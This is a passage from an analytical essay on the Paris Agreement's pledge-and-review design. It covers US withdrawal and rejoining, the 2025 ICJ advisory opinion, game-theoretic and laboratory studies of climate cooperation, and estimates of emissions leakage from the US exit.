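Japan did not breach any clear rule when it left its target unchanged in 2020. The Paris conference had asked countries with 2030 targets to "communicate or update" them by 2020, and a government could argue that repeating an existing target did not count as a new NDC. Climate groups criticised the decision, but the committee under Article 15 had no power to consider it. Japan raised its target to 46% after a new prime minister, Yoshihide Suga, promised net zero emissions by 2050. That promise and pressure from other governments probably contributed more to the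 increase than any procedure in the treaty did.

Japan's 2025 submission followed the design more closely. According to the stocktake, a path to 1.5°C required world emissions in 2035 to be 60% below their 2019 level, and Japan chose the same percentage. But it measured its cut from 2013, when its emissions were considerably higher. Measured from 2019, the cut is a little over 50%. Japan also submitted eight days after the UN deadline, without consequence. Over the full cycle, Japan's pledge became much stronger and its reporting let outsiders track its progress, but the government still chose the target, the baseline and the submission date.

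### What American politics changed

President Obama had neither the two-thirds of the Senate needed to ratify a treaty nor majorities in both houses of Congress, as Just Security's *The last-minute “correction” that might have saved the Paris climate accord* explains. His administration therefore needed an agreement he could accept on executive authority alone.

Werksman describes the test negotiators came to apply. The agreement had to fall within the president's general foreign policy powers. It could not add obligations beyond those needed to carry out the UNFCCC, which the Senate had approved in 1992. The government also had to be able to implement it under laws Congress had already passed. There were few precedents, and nobody was sure where the limits lay, so the administration wanted a margin of safety.

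The test shaped several parts of the agreement. It is the main reason Article 4 requires countries to pursue measures but not to implement their NDCs, since the president could not guarantee a target that might need new legislation. Article 9 obliges rich countries to provide climate finance, but only "in continuation of their existing obligations" under the UNFCCC, and it sets no amount. The choice of "Agreement" over "Protocol" may also have been a concession. Werksman attributes it to American sensitivities, though Bodansky suggests that some states wanted to avoid implying that Paris was subordinate to the convention.

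The best-known change came on the last day, 12 December 2015. Earlier drafts had said that developed countries "should" take the lead by adopting economy-wide emission targets. The final draft used "shall", which would have created a legal duty for rich countries only. That threatened both the executive route and the American demand for equal treatment with China. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, later recalled his reaction: "We cannot do this and we will not do this." *The last minute correction to Paris* (2015), a post on the law blog Balkinization, quotes him as saying that the president would be unable to support the agreement unless the word was changed. The French hosts called the word a clerical error, and the secretariat read out the correction among some minor ones. The conference then adopted the text by acclamation.

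China and India, like the United States, did not want binding targets in the Paris Agreement, and India had resisted even the idea of a treaty. Without American constraints, the European Union might have won the duty to implement NDCs that it sought, and perhaps firmer language on finance, but a return to Kyoto's method would still have been unlikely.

### Easy to join and easy to leave

The executive route worked quickly. The United States and China joined on the same day in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force that November, four days before Donald Trump won the US presidential election. The Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years to enter into force.

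In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw. He needed no vote in Congress, just as Obama had needed none to join. There was also no law to repeal, because the agreement had required no new American legislation. Canada's government, by contrast, had a domestic law to repeal when it left Kyoto. Werksman argues that agreements survive changes of government better when more than one branch has approved them.

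Senate approval might not have kept the United States in the Paris Agreement. American presidents have ended Senate-approved treaties on their own before, including the defence treaty with Taiwan in 1979 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002. The Senate also approved the UNFCCC, which the United States is now leaving without a Senate vote. Approval might have given the agreement supporters in Congress and laws that outlast a president. But requiring it would have made joining impossible in 2016, because the votes were not there. The alternative to an agreement that the United States could easily leave was probably one that it never joined, as with Kyoto.

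The same easy terms let the United States return. President Biden filed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office in January 2021, and the country was a party again within a month. Rejoining would have been far harder if the agreement had needed the votes of 67 senators.

### The International Court of Justice and the limits of free choice

For ten years, most governments assumed that the Paris Agreement let each of them decide what to promise. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change. The Court answered on 23 July 2025 with a unanimous opinion, only the fifth in its history, according to the American Society of International Law.

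In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the judges rejected some states' argument that the content of an NDC was entirely their own affair. They treated the ratchet as a legal standard, reading "will" in Article 4 as prescriptive and requiring a party's NDCs to become more demanding over time. The Court also held that 1.5°C is now the main temperature goal because the parties had endorsed it in later COP decisions. Each party must do its utmost to make its NDC reflect its highest possible ambition, and all the NDCs together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

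The Court sided with Werksman's reading over Bodansky's on carrying out the pledges. It held that every party has its own binding duty to take measures reasonably capable of achieving its NDC, including rules for private companies. The duty is still one of conduct, so a government breaks the law if it files a target and then does nothing, but not if it makes a serious effort and misses the target.

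UNEP's latest figures imply that the current NDCs fail the collective standard by a wide margin, but that standard is difficult to apply to any one country. The Court listed factors to consider, such as past emissions, level of development and national circumstances, but gave no formula for turning them into a number. The negotiators left the same gap in Article 14, so a government accused of promising too little can still dispute its share.

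The Court also found duties in customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. States must use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, and must cooperate in good faith. IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) notes that the Court rejected some high-emitting countries' argument that the climate treaties took precedence in defining their obligations. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, stresses that both treaty and custom now require states to do their utmost.

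A country that leaves Paris still has its duties under customary international law, and its legal position may even get worse. Full compliance with the climate treaties, as the Court interprets them, suggests that a state is substantially meeting those duties. A state outside the treaties can show the same by cooperating in an equivalent way, but otherwise it bears the full burden of showing that its policies are lawful. On this view, the United States gave up a convenient defence when it withdrew.

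The Paris targets are still non-binding in the sense that no party must meet its target, but if the Court is right about the law, a party may not promise whatever it likes or ignore its promise. The opinion is advisory, though, and the compliance committee still may not examine the content of an NDC. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so another state could not easily sue either of them there. The opinion is more likely to have effect in national courts, mainly in countries whose governments obey court rulings on climate policy.

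The judges may also have revived the problem Stern described in 2015. So many governments joined Paris partly because they believed they would control the content of their pledges, but ten years later a court told them that their control was limited. Governments considering another pledge-and-review agreement may now offer less, or hesitate to join, if they expect judges to read stricter duties into it later.

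## What theory and laboratory experiments said about pledges without enforcement

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett published a model that much of the later theory builds on. He reasoned that because no third party can make a state keep its word, an agreement will last only if it is self-enforcing. This means that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given how the others would respond. He concluded that such agreements can do little when many countries share the resource.

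### Why one exit can end a deep agreement

In a hypothetical group of ten identical countries, each can make a deep cut in emissions that costs it 10 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. A country that cuts alone loses 7, so none does. If all ten cut, each pays 10, receives 30 and ends up 20 better off.

| Countries making the deep cut | Gain to each that cuts | Gain to each that does not |
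|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | (none left) |

The smallest group that gains by cutting together has four members, who each receive 12 and pay 10. None of them leaves, because the other three would then receive only 9 each for the 10 they pay and would stop cutting, which would reduce the departing member's net gain from 2 to 0. The six outsiders have no reason to join, because each already receives 12 without paying and would net only 5 as a fifth member.

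No group larger than four is stable. When a member leaves a group of five, the other four still gain by cutting emissions, so they keep doing it, and the leaver's gain rises from 5 to 12. A country that leaves a group of ten raises its gain from 20 to 27. The stable group of four produces a total gain of 80 for the world, most of which goes to outsiders. Full cooperation would produce 200.

In a model like this, a large agreement is stable only when the cuts are worth little. If each cut gave every country 6 instead of 3, two countries would be enough to cover their costs, and the stable group would shrink to two. All ten would stay together only if the cuts were worth so little that nine countries could not cover their costs. At a benefit of 1.1, for instance, nine members would each receive 9.9 at a cost of 10, and full cooperation would gain each country only 1.

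The threat of collapse keeps the four members together, but if one leaves anyway, the agreement collapses. A new government might leave because it does not care about losing 2, and the other three would then stop cooperating. An outsider could rescue the agreement by taking the empty place, and would then receive 2 instead of 0. But each outsider would prefer that another one join, because it would receive 12 by staying out.

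Governments did not behave quite like this when the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol. The others went ahead, but they also gave Japan and Russia generous forest credits. In the example, this would be like lowering the cost of 10 until enough countries were willing to pay it.

Barrett's paper also models countries that meet repeatedly and can punish a cheat later. If all ten are cutting emissions and one stops, the other nine can threaten to stop too. But each of them still gains 17 by carrying on and would get nothing by stopping, so the cheat may expect them to forgive it. Barrett therefore counted only punishments that the other countries would not want to call off. FAO's *Chapter 4. International environmental agreements reconsidered*, an analysis from the UN's food and agriculture agency, mentions a plant protection agreement for Southeast Asia and the Pacific, signed by 22 countries,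 that ends automatically if it has fewer than three parties. The FAO analysis also includes a repeated model, in which even endless repetition sustains full cooperation only up to a limited number of countries.

This pessimism was common among economists long before governments gave up on binding targets. Tol recounts that the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, stated the finding clearly in a late draft of its 2014 summary for policymakers, but that the statement was cut during review by government representatives.

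### Cheap cuts survive an exit

Now suppose each of the ten countries can also make a cheap cut, which costs it 2 and brings every country a benefit of 3. A country gains 1 by making this cut alone, so all ten make it, and each ends up 28 better off. Under pledge and review, these are the only cuts the ten will make. If one country leaves and abandons even its cheap cut, each of the others loses 3. The remaining countries still gain by making their own cheap cuts, so they keep making them however many others leave.

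One country's withdrawal would not lead others to abandon their cuts, because they would make the same cuts without the agreement. The agreement would pass all five tests of survival, apart from the loss of the leaver's own cut, but it would have no depth. The countries would forgo deep cuts, which would be worth another 20 to each country if all ten made them.

These results assume that countries are identical, care only about their own costs and benefits, and cannot reward or punish each other in other ways. Differences in size matter a great deal when the country is a major power, and researchers who later modelled the US exit allowed for them. Paris could also do better than the example if bargaining, the opinion of other governments or politics at home led countries to pledge more than they would choose alone, and then to keep those pledges.

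### Harstad's comparison of Kyoto and Paris

The economist Bård Harstad has argued from theory that smaller demands can produce larger total cuts. His *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2020) compares two ways of setting targets. At Kyoto, governments traded concessions, and each accepted a tougher target because others did. Harstad models this as bargaining in which every member's target gives full weight to the other members' welfare. Under pledge and review, each country chooses its own target, so it gives the others' welfare a smaller weight, *w*, between 0 and 1.

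With *n* members, the part of each country's pledge that goes beyond what it would do anyway is proportional to *w* × (*n* − 1). If the membership is fixed, Kyoto's method is better because its weight of *w* = 1 gives the largest cuts and the highest welfare for everyone.

But countries can stay out, and smaller pledges make joining less of a burden. In Harstad's model, a group is stable with up to 1 + 2/*w* members. A weight (*w*) of 1 gives a group of three, about as small as Barrett's, while a weight of 0.1 gives a group of 21. Each member pledges the same amount in both cases, because the weight times the number of other members is always 2. The larger group therefore cuts seven times as much in total.

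Under the same formula, if one country drops out before a round of pledging, the others pledge less because each has fewer partners to take into account. In a group of three, the remaining two halve their pledges, while in a group of 195, the others lower theirs by about 0.5%. This is a good theoretical reason to expect a broad, shallow agreement to withstand an exit. But the model gives all countries equal weight, so it describes the loss of an average member rather than the loss of the United States.

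Harstad also uses the model to explain why governments switched from Kyoto's method to pledge and review. Some countries may take part under either method, such as members of the European Union, which cannot easily opt out of an EU policy. These committed countries prefer pledge and review only if there are 28 or fewer of them, assuming it attracts 195 countries. Harstad counts 37 in the 1990s, enough that they would prefer Kyoto's method, and argues that later refusals reduced the number while emerging economies became more important to include.

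Countries may prefer pledge and review even when another design would cut emissions more. By Harstad's formulas, 28 countries using Kyoto's method would together make almost twice the extra cuts of 195 countries using pledge and review, but the 28 would still choose pledge and review because it spares them most of the cost. Harstad acknowledges that committed countries switch to it too soon from the world's point of view.

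The model depends on strong assumptions. Benefits rise in proportion to emissions cuts, costs rise with the square of the cuts, and for most of the analysis countries carry out whatever they pledge. Harstad relaxes the last assumption near the end and finds that modest pledges are easier to sustain without enforcement because countries gain less by breaking them. He also derives the weight *w* from a game in which any party can reject the whole set of pledges and cause a delay, and no party knows exactly how patient the others are. At Paris, by contrast, no government had to approve another's NDC, and each could have left its own unchanged even if others objected.

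Other economists have reversed the result by changing the assumptions about costs. Eichner and Schopf (2020), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, let the cost of green investment depend on how much a country has already built. Kyoto's method then did better on both emissions and welfare in a large set of cases. In a later paper with the same title, Eichner and Schopf (2021) used a different version of the game and again found that Kyoto's small group often came out ahead, because each member cut much more. Theory alone does not show which design cuts emissions more, but it does support the narrower point that asking less of countries brings more of them in.

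### Pledge and review in the laboratory

Experiments can test how people respond when others judge their promises, which these models mostly assume. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, paid 195 students in Magdeburg to play a climate game in groups of five.

Each player had 5 black chips worth 10 cents each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, which stood for cheap and expensive ways to cut emissions. Players could keep each chip or contribute it, which paid 5 cents to everyone in the group. If a group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a catastrophe cost every player €20. The risk fell steadily with each chip above 50 and reached zero at 100. Contributing a red chip beyond the fiftieth cost its owner €1 but was worth 45 cents to each player and €2.25 to the group, including the value of the lower risk. Each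 player would end up with €24 if everyone cooperated fully, but only €14.50 if everyone acted purely out of self-interest.

The players first chose a group target, then pledged individual contributions, and then contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, the players also graded each other on the German school scale of 1 to 6, before the contributions, between the two rounds or after them, depending on the version. The grades had no effect on anyone's money.

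Review had more effect on promises than on contributions. Players proposed group targets about 13 chips higher when they knew grading would take place before or after the contributions, and pledges rose somewhat too. Contributions did not rise significantly when grading came before or between the rounds. Grading at the end had the best result, with contributions 19% higher than without review and an average risk of catastrophe of 62% instead of 84%. Even that result is uncertain, because each version had only about ten groups. If review had no effect, a difference this large would still occur about one time in nine.

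Players who pledged little nearly always contributed little, but so did some who pledged a lot. Players who graded each other before anyone had contributed had only pledges to judge, and they gave higher grades for higher pledges. Once they could see contributions, high pledges did not earn better grades, and at the end players gave lower grades to those who had pledged more than they contributed.

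The more cooperative players in the experiment also reacted to free-riders by giving less in the second round. Barrett and Dannenberg counted players who gave five chips or fewer in the first round as free-riders. The 11 most successful groups had one free-rider in total, while the 6 groups that made catastrophe certain averaged 1.66 each. These results are a warning for Paris, but one player in five is a much larger share of a group than one country in 195, and the students knew exactly what everyone had contributed. They also played for real only once, had no voters to answer to and could not leave the group.

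*Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021) found a better result with a stronger form of review. Two players each pledged part of a stake of 12, and either could vote to reject the pair of pledges. In the simplest version, both players kept their 12 after a rejection. Adding the vote made players better off on average, and in the simplest version the improvement lasted through all twenty rounds, whereas cooperation in such games usually decays. Harstad's theory predicts that the vote should help only when players are uncertain what will happen after a rejection, but in the experiment uncertainty made the vote less effective. Lippert and Tremewan suggest that the vote lets cooperative people test a partner without the risk of being exploited.

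A party to Paris that finds one pledge too low cannot cancel the others, so Lippert and Tremewan's result supports a design that governments did not adopt. In *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) reported another experiment, in which pledge and review did not improve cooperation, though they thought it could act as a safeguard. Starting with easier forms of cooperation did not build trust either, which counts against the hope that modest first pledges will naturally lead to stronger ones.

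### Pressure from inside a country

Players in laboratory experiments decide alone, but governments face pressure from voters, companies and campaigners. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016) argue that these domestic groups will largely determine whether the agreement works, because other governments have so little power to enforce it.

They compare climate with trade. If a country breaks a trade agreement, its partners can withdraw benefits from that country alone, and their own exporters will often support them. Nobody can withhold a cooler climate from one country. Trade sanctions could be used instead, but they also hurt businesses in the country that imposes them. Sanctions worked for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, because substitutes for the gases turned out to be cheap and few countries stayed outside the treaty.

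Keohane and Oppenheimer also observe that the European Union cannot credibly threaten to cut emissions less when others fail to perform, because its own politics would not allow it. They treat this as a bargaining weakness, but it is a strength after a major power withdraws, since a party that cannot credibly threaten to cut less is also unlikely to do so. The EU's acceptance of a second Kyoto target fits this well.

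They set demanding conditions for success. Rich and newly industrialising countries must both be willing to take costly action, and the rich must transfer money to poorer partners. Domestic groups that favour climate action must be able to use the agreement to pressure their own governments, much as campaigners have used unenforced human rights treaties. This political argument has not been tested, and it assumes that such groups have some influence, which is doubtful in many authoritarian states. An American exit damages two of the conditions by removing a large donor and depriving American campaigners of a national pledge to cite.

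Elections create another difficulty, since the government that makes a pledge may not be the one that has to carry it out. In *Shaming Paris*, Melnick and Smith (2025) model a country with a green party and a brown party, which finds emission cuts more burdensome. The party in office sets the national pledge, an election follows, and the winner decides how much to cut. If the cuts fall short of the pledge, other countries shame the government, which damages its reputation.

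Putting numbers into their formulas shows how a pledge can constrain a successor. Suppose that without a pledge the green party would choose a cut of 1 unit, and the brown party, whose costs are twice as high, would choose 0.5. Suppose also that the shame of missing a pledge is as bad for the government as losing the benefit of 0.09 units of cuts. A brown government will then meet any pledge up to 0.8. A green government that expects to lose should pledge exactly 0.8, which raises its successor's cut from 0.5 to 0.8. A more ambitious pledge of 1 would achieve less, because the brown party would accept the shame and cut only 0.5.

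When parties care mainly about winning, a brown government has an incentive to set a very high target it has no intention of meeting, because the green party would try to meet it and so look expensive to voters. Melnick and Smith mention Britain, where Boris Johnson's Conservative government pledged a 68% cut in emissions by 2030. Less than three years later Rishi Sunak, a later Conservative prime minister, delayed some of the measures needed to reach net zero and hoped to present his party as the cheaper choice. The Conservatives lost the 2024 election anyway, mostly over other issues. The case illustrates the incentive but does not show that Johnson had it in mind.

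The model leaves out withdrawal. A brown government that dislikes its predecessor's pledge can leave the agreement, as the United States did, so a pledge constrains it only if leaving would harm it as much as missing the target. Melnick and Smith also assume that one country's pledge has no direct effect on any other's. Their model can therefore explain why a country's effort changes with its government, but not whether that change spreads to other countries.

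### Penalties and climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 that willing countries form a climate club. Members would take on costly emissions cuts and charge tariffs on imports from non-members to make staying out expensive.

In the ten-country example, a country that joins a group already making deep cuts pays 10 and gets back 3 from its own cut, so staying out saves it 7. Any penalty above 7 would therefore bring everyone in. But the penalty from a tariff grows with the number of countries that charge it. Suppose each member's tariff costs an outsider 1. A country that left a club of ten would lose 9 to save 7, so it stays. A club of four imposes a penalty of only 4, so nobody joins. The club therefore has to start large, because a small one cannot grow one country at a time.

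Such a club can survive one exit, because each of the remaining nine members would still lose 8 by leaving. After two exits, a member would lose exactly as much as it saved by leaving. After three, each of the remaining seven would gain by leaving, and the club would shrink back to four. A major power's exit could have the same effect as several small ones, since it would remove a large part of the trade that made the tariffs effective.

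In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) used a simple model to study linking trade to climate. At best, the link leaves countries with a coordination problem, in which everyone may join or hardly anyone may, and theory cannot reliably predict which. In their laboratory tests, the link sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, depending on how much the players stood to gain from cooperating on trade.

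The example leaves out what tariffs cost the countries that impose them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. He preferred separate agreements on individual gases. Barrett and Dannenberg made a similar suggestion in 2016 and pointed to talks on extending the Montreal Protocol to HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Governments adopted that extension as an amendment in Kigali the same year.

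In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018), an early summary of his model, Harstad argued that the main benefit of clubs may be more demanding targets rather than more members. If leaving a club means losing trade advantages, its members can bargain over such targets, as at Kyoto, without losing too many countries.

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation*, compare sanctions on outsiders with rewards for members, using a model in which regions can join or leave a climate coalition at any time. Rewards such as shared technology and lower tariffs between members sustained coalitions of about the same size as sanctions. The rewards left the regions better off overall, but the sanctions cut emissions more.

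Their coalitions also shrink as the world warms. Members respond to rising damage by cutting emissions further than outsiders do, so the advantage of staying outside grows. The risk of abrupt, lasting damage from a climate tipping point makes this worse by giving regions another reason to let others make the cuts. Rich regions form the stable core, while developing regions join and leave.

So far under Paris, a rich country has left and developing countries have stayed, the opposite of what the model predicts. This does not refute Cai and colleagues, because coalitions in their model choose members' emissions jointly, which countries do not do under Paris. A more serious limitation is that regions in the model earn their income by emitting, and the model leaves out any gain from clean energy. Because solar power and electric vehicles are getting cheaper, the model probably overstates how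 tempting it is to stay out.

Penalties can also discourage countries from promising much, as Todd Stern argued before Paris. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, studied this with four software agents that learned climate policy by trial and error. Each agent stood for a country in a simulation running from 2016 to 2085. Every year the agents could offer each other deals on cutting methane and accept or reject them. Each agent then decided how much to cut.

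| Penalty for breaking a deal | Highest average cut accepted (1 = full effort) | Broken commitments | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | no penalty applied | 1.54 to 1.56°C |
| Low | 0.68 | 5 to 15 of 69 | 1.47 to 1.48°C |
| Medium | 0.83 | none | 1.47°C |
| High | 0.32 | none | 1.47 to 1.48°C |

Deals without penalties did little to stop free-riding. Low and medium penalties improved the group's outcome, and the medium penalty ended violations. Under the high penalty, the agents avoided ambitious deals, and in at least one run an agent accepted no deals at all. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues conclude that excessive penalties discourage commitment. Their figures support this for the deals, but peak warming under the high penalty was about the same as under the milder ones and lower than with no penalty. The four agents were identical, each setting was run only three times,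 and each deal involved only two agents. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present the work as a way to study agreement design, not as a forecast of what countries would do.

### Pledges that depend on other pledges

A country can also protect itself from free-riders by promising to do more only if others do. Before the Copenhagen conference, the European Union offered to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020 on its own and by 30% if other countries made comparable efforts, but it never moved to 30%. Few NDCs under Paris depend in any precise way on what other countries cut.

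In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023), Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues propose that countries write such conditions into national law. They took the idea from an American compact in which states agree to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough states have joined.

In their example, country A passes a law offering to cut 1 billion tonnes of carbon for every 2 billion cut worldwide, up to 10 billion a year. Countries B, C and D then each offer 8 billion if the world total reaches at least 30 billion. The four offers add up to 34 billion, which satisfies every condition, so all four laws take effect without a treaty. (The figures are only illustrative, since the world emits roughly a third of that amount from fossil fuels each year.)

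In theory, rational countries using this method can reach an outcome that no group of them could improve on by acting together. In simulations by Heitzig and colleagues, learning agents did clearly better with conditional offers than without negotiations in a simple game, but the results were mixed in a fuller model of the world economy. The researchers assumed full compliance, and their proposal relies on laws that a later government can repeal.

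An exit could undo the whole arrangement. If D repealed its law, the other three offers would add up to only 26 billion tonnes. B and C would no longer be bound, and A, which promised only to match others, would have no cuts to match. Heitzig and colleagues suggest smoother conditions, under which a country adjusts its cut gradually as the others change theirs. This would prevent a sudden collapse, but every remaining country would cut somewhat less after an exit.

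## 2017 to 2020: the first US withdrawal and the forecasts of its effects

On 1 June 2017, less than seven months after the Paris Agreement came into force, President Trump announced that the United States would leave it. In the coalition models of the 1990s, losing one member could end a deep agreement but would have little effect on a shallow one. Within hours of the announcement, scholars began publishing forecasts of what the other parties would do.

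### From announcement to exit

Trump offered to negotiate either a return to Paris or a new agreement on better terms, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces U.S. Withdrawal From the Paris Climate Accord*. France, Germany and Italy expressed regret in a joint statement and refused to renegotiate, as Democracy Now! reported, and no talks took place. Trump also said his administration would immediately stop carrying out the agreement. The administration had already begun to dismantle the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's main measure for meeting the American pledge.

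The legal exit came 41 months after the announcement. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first day that Article 28 allowed (United Nations, 2019), and the withdrawal took effect a year later, the day after the election that Trump lost. The United States rejoined under President Biden on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement. No COP met during that time because governments had postponed the 2020 conference due to the pandemic.

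Because of the delay, American officials stayed in the negotiations even though their government was no longer working towards its target. Other governments had known since June 2017 that the United States would not try to meet its pledge, so any contagion could have begun then.

### What other governments did

At the G20 summit in Hamburg five weeks after the announcement, the other 19 members declared the Paris Agreement "irreversible" and took note of the American decision. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2017), in *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement*, describe the United States as totally isolated at the summit. According to *The impact of the US retreat from the Paris Agreement* (Pickering, McGee and colleagues, 2017), Indonesia and Saudi Arabia had reportedly been reconsidering their commitment beforehand, but both joined the declaration. The same 19 members repeated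 their commitment in 2018 and 2019.

About 40 more states joined the agreement between the US announcement and the US exit, including Syria and Nicaragua. Nicaragua had at first refused because it thought the agreement was too weak. Russia joined in October 2019. Pickering and colleagues had predicted that Russia would get less for ratifying Paris than it had for ratifying Kyoto, because Paris was already in force without it, and Russia did join without comparable concessions. It also gave up little, because its emissions had fallen so far after the Soviet collapse that it could let them rise and still meet its pledge to keep them below roughly 70% of their 1990 level.

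Turkey and Brazil came closer to following the United States. Turkey had signed the agreement but not ratified it, and after the Hamburg summit President Erdoğan said it might not ratify, citing the loss of American climate finance. It ratified only in October 2021, when lenders were offering it about $3.2 billion for clean energy. Jair Bolsonaro threatened during his 2018 presidential campaign to take Brazil out of the agreement. After he won, Brazil withdrew its offer to host the next COP but did not leave the agreement.

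Trade probably helped keep Brazil in the Paris Agreement. The European Union was finishing a trade deal with Brazil and its neighbours, and in June 2019 President Macron of France said he would not sign it if Brazil left. Brazilian farm exporters also wanted to stay. But membership did little to restrain the government. By 2020 deforestation in the Amazon had reached its highest level in twelve years. That December, Brazil submitted a pledge with the same percentage cut for 2030 but a revised baseline, which allowed about 400 million tonnes more emissions in 2030.

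China made the most important promise of the period. On 22 September 2020, six weeks before the American election, President Xi Jinping told the UN General Assembly that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak before 2030 and that it would become carbon neutral before 2060. China had previously pledged that emissions would peak around 2030. In *Boston Review*, the journalist David Wallace-Wells later called the predictions that Trump would deal Paris a devastating blow "another obituary written too quickly".

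Xi's promise is evidence against the idea that China would do less because the United States had stopped trying. It does not prove that China ignored American behaviour, since Xi may have expected a new president or enjoyed the contrast with the current one. The target was also forty years away, and in 2020 China commissioned about 38 gigawatts of new coal power, roughly three times as much as the rest of the world combined.

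### States, cities and climate finance

Some US mayors and governors tried to take over the national government's commitment. The mayors of 83 cities, home to more than 40 million people, promised to uphold the goals of Paris, and the governors of California, New York and Washington formed an alliance covering about a fifth of the US population and economy. The climate policy specialist Angel Hsu gave these figures in Duck of Minerva's *Duck Forum on Paris Withdrawal* (2017), a collection of scholars' forecasts that the political science blog published on the day of the announcement. Kelly Levin of the World Resources Institute told Gabbatiss (2020), for *Four more years of Donald Trump could ‘delay global emissions cuts’*, that the states, cities and counties supporting the agreement by 2020 accounted for two thirds of the US economy.

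It is hard to say how much these promises reduced emissions. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf considered some local climate policy mostly for show, though they thought that state quotas for renewable electricity had worked. They predicted that without new federal policies, American emissions would stay flat or fall, but not fast enough to meet the pledge. This was about right, as total emissions were roughly the same in 2019 as in 2016. By 2019, power plants had cut their carbon dioxide emissions by about a third from the 2005 level, largely because cheap gas and wind power had displaced coal. The Clean Power Plan had aimed to achieve that cut by 2030.

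The federal government's money was harder to replace. President Obama had pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, and delivered $1 billion. Trump's government paid none of the rest, leaving the fund about a fifth short of its initial $10.3 billion.

Urpelainen and Van de Graaf considered the loss of climate finance the most serious threat from the American exit. The United States had provided more than a tenth of public climate finance for developing countries in 2013 and 2014. Private investors were unlikely to replace that money in the poorest countries, where much of it pays for infrastructure, better administration and other things that bring no quick return. The loss also put at risk the conditional parts of developing countries' NDCs.

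Other donors made up part of the loss. In October 2019, 27 countries promised the fund $9.8 billion for its next four years, and Britain, France and Germany doubled their earlier contributions. Australia, like the United States, gave nothing. Rich countries had promised to mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, later counted $83.3 billion for that year. The missing American money was part of the shortfall, but the total had risen every year since 2016, so donors in general did not follow the United States in cutting back.

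### Direct loss, leakage and contagion

A country's exit can raise world emissions in several ways, and the forecasts differ mainly in which ones they include. The direct loss is the emissions cut that the departing country abandons. Leakage is a further rise in that country's emissions caused by the cuts other countries still make. Contagion is a change in the other countries' own behaviour.

Larch and Wanner (2018) set out a model of direct loss and leakage in *Trade, Fossil Fuel Supply, and Leakage*, two years before the exit took effect. The results here come from their later version, *The Consequences of Unilateral Withdrawals from the Paris Agreement* (2022), in which they converted each country's NDC into a percentage cut from the emissions expected in 2030 without climate policy. Together, the pledges would cut world emissions by 25.4%. They then removed the target of each of 140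 countries in turn, while all the others met theirs by taxing carbon.

| Country that leaves | Direct loss | Leakage | Total share of the world cut lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.8% | 6.4% | 38.2% |
| China | 11.9% | 12.2% | 24.1% |
| European Union | 18.5% | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| Japan | 5.6% | 2.0% | 7.6% |
| India | 0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

A US withdrawal would cause a much larger direct loss of emissions cuts than a Chinese one, although the United States emits less, because the US pledge amounted to a 47% cut and China's to only 11.3%. India's pledge required no cut by this measure, so its withdrawal would cause no direct loss. It would still do some harm, because India would no longer have to keep its emissions from rising as fuel became cheaper.

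This fall in fuel prices causes nearly all the leakage in the model. When the remaining countries tax carbon, they buy less coal, oil and gas, so the world price drops and American producers switch to methods that burn more fuel. American emissions rise 9.5% as a result, which cancels 9.4% of the cuts made elsewhere. Those cuts are 68.2% of the original world total, so leakage cancels 6.4% of that total. Very little heavy industry moves to the United States.

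The size of the leakage depends on how fuel producers respond to lower prices. Larch and Wanner assumed that a 1% fall in price reduces supply by 2%. If it reduced supply by 5%, a US exit would eliminate 34.6% of the cut in world emissions, and if it reduced supply by only 1%, the exit would eliminate 43.6%. In a standard scenario that other researchers had used, their model also produced more leakage than most earlier models.

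The 31.8% estimate is uncertain because it depends on what each country would have emitted without a pledge. If US emissions would have been lower than Larch and Wanner assumed, the country abandoned a smaller cut. Other researchers, cited by Sælen and co-authors in a paper discussed below, put the loss from a US withdrawal at only 8.8 to 13.4%. Larch and Wanner also compare a United States that meets its target with one that has no climate policy, which is not the same as comparing a member with a non-member.

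The model excludes contagion by assuming that every other country keeps its promise. If other countries cut emissions less, fuel prices would fall less and there would be less leakage, but the world would also lose some of those countries' cuts. The later published version, *The consequences of non-participation in the Paris Agreement* (Larch and Wanner, 2024), found that most countries would gain very little by staying out alone, which suggests that few would have had an economic reason to follow the United States.

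### How strongly countries respond to each other

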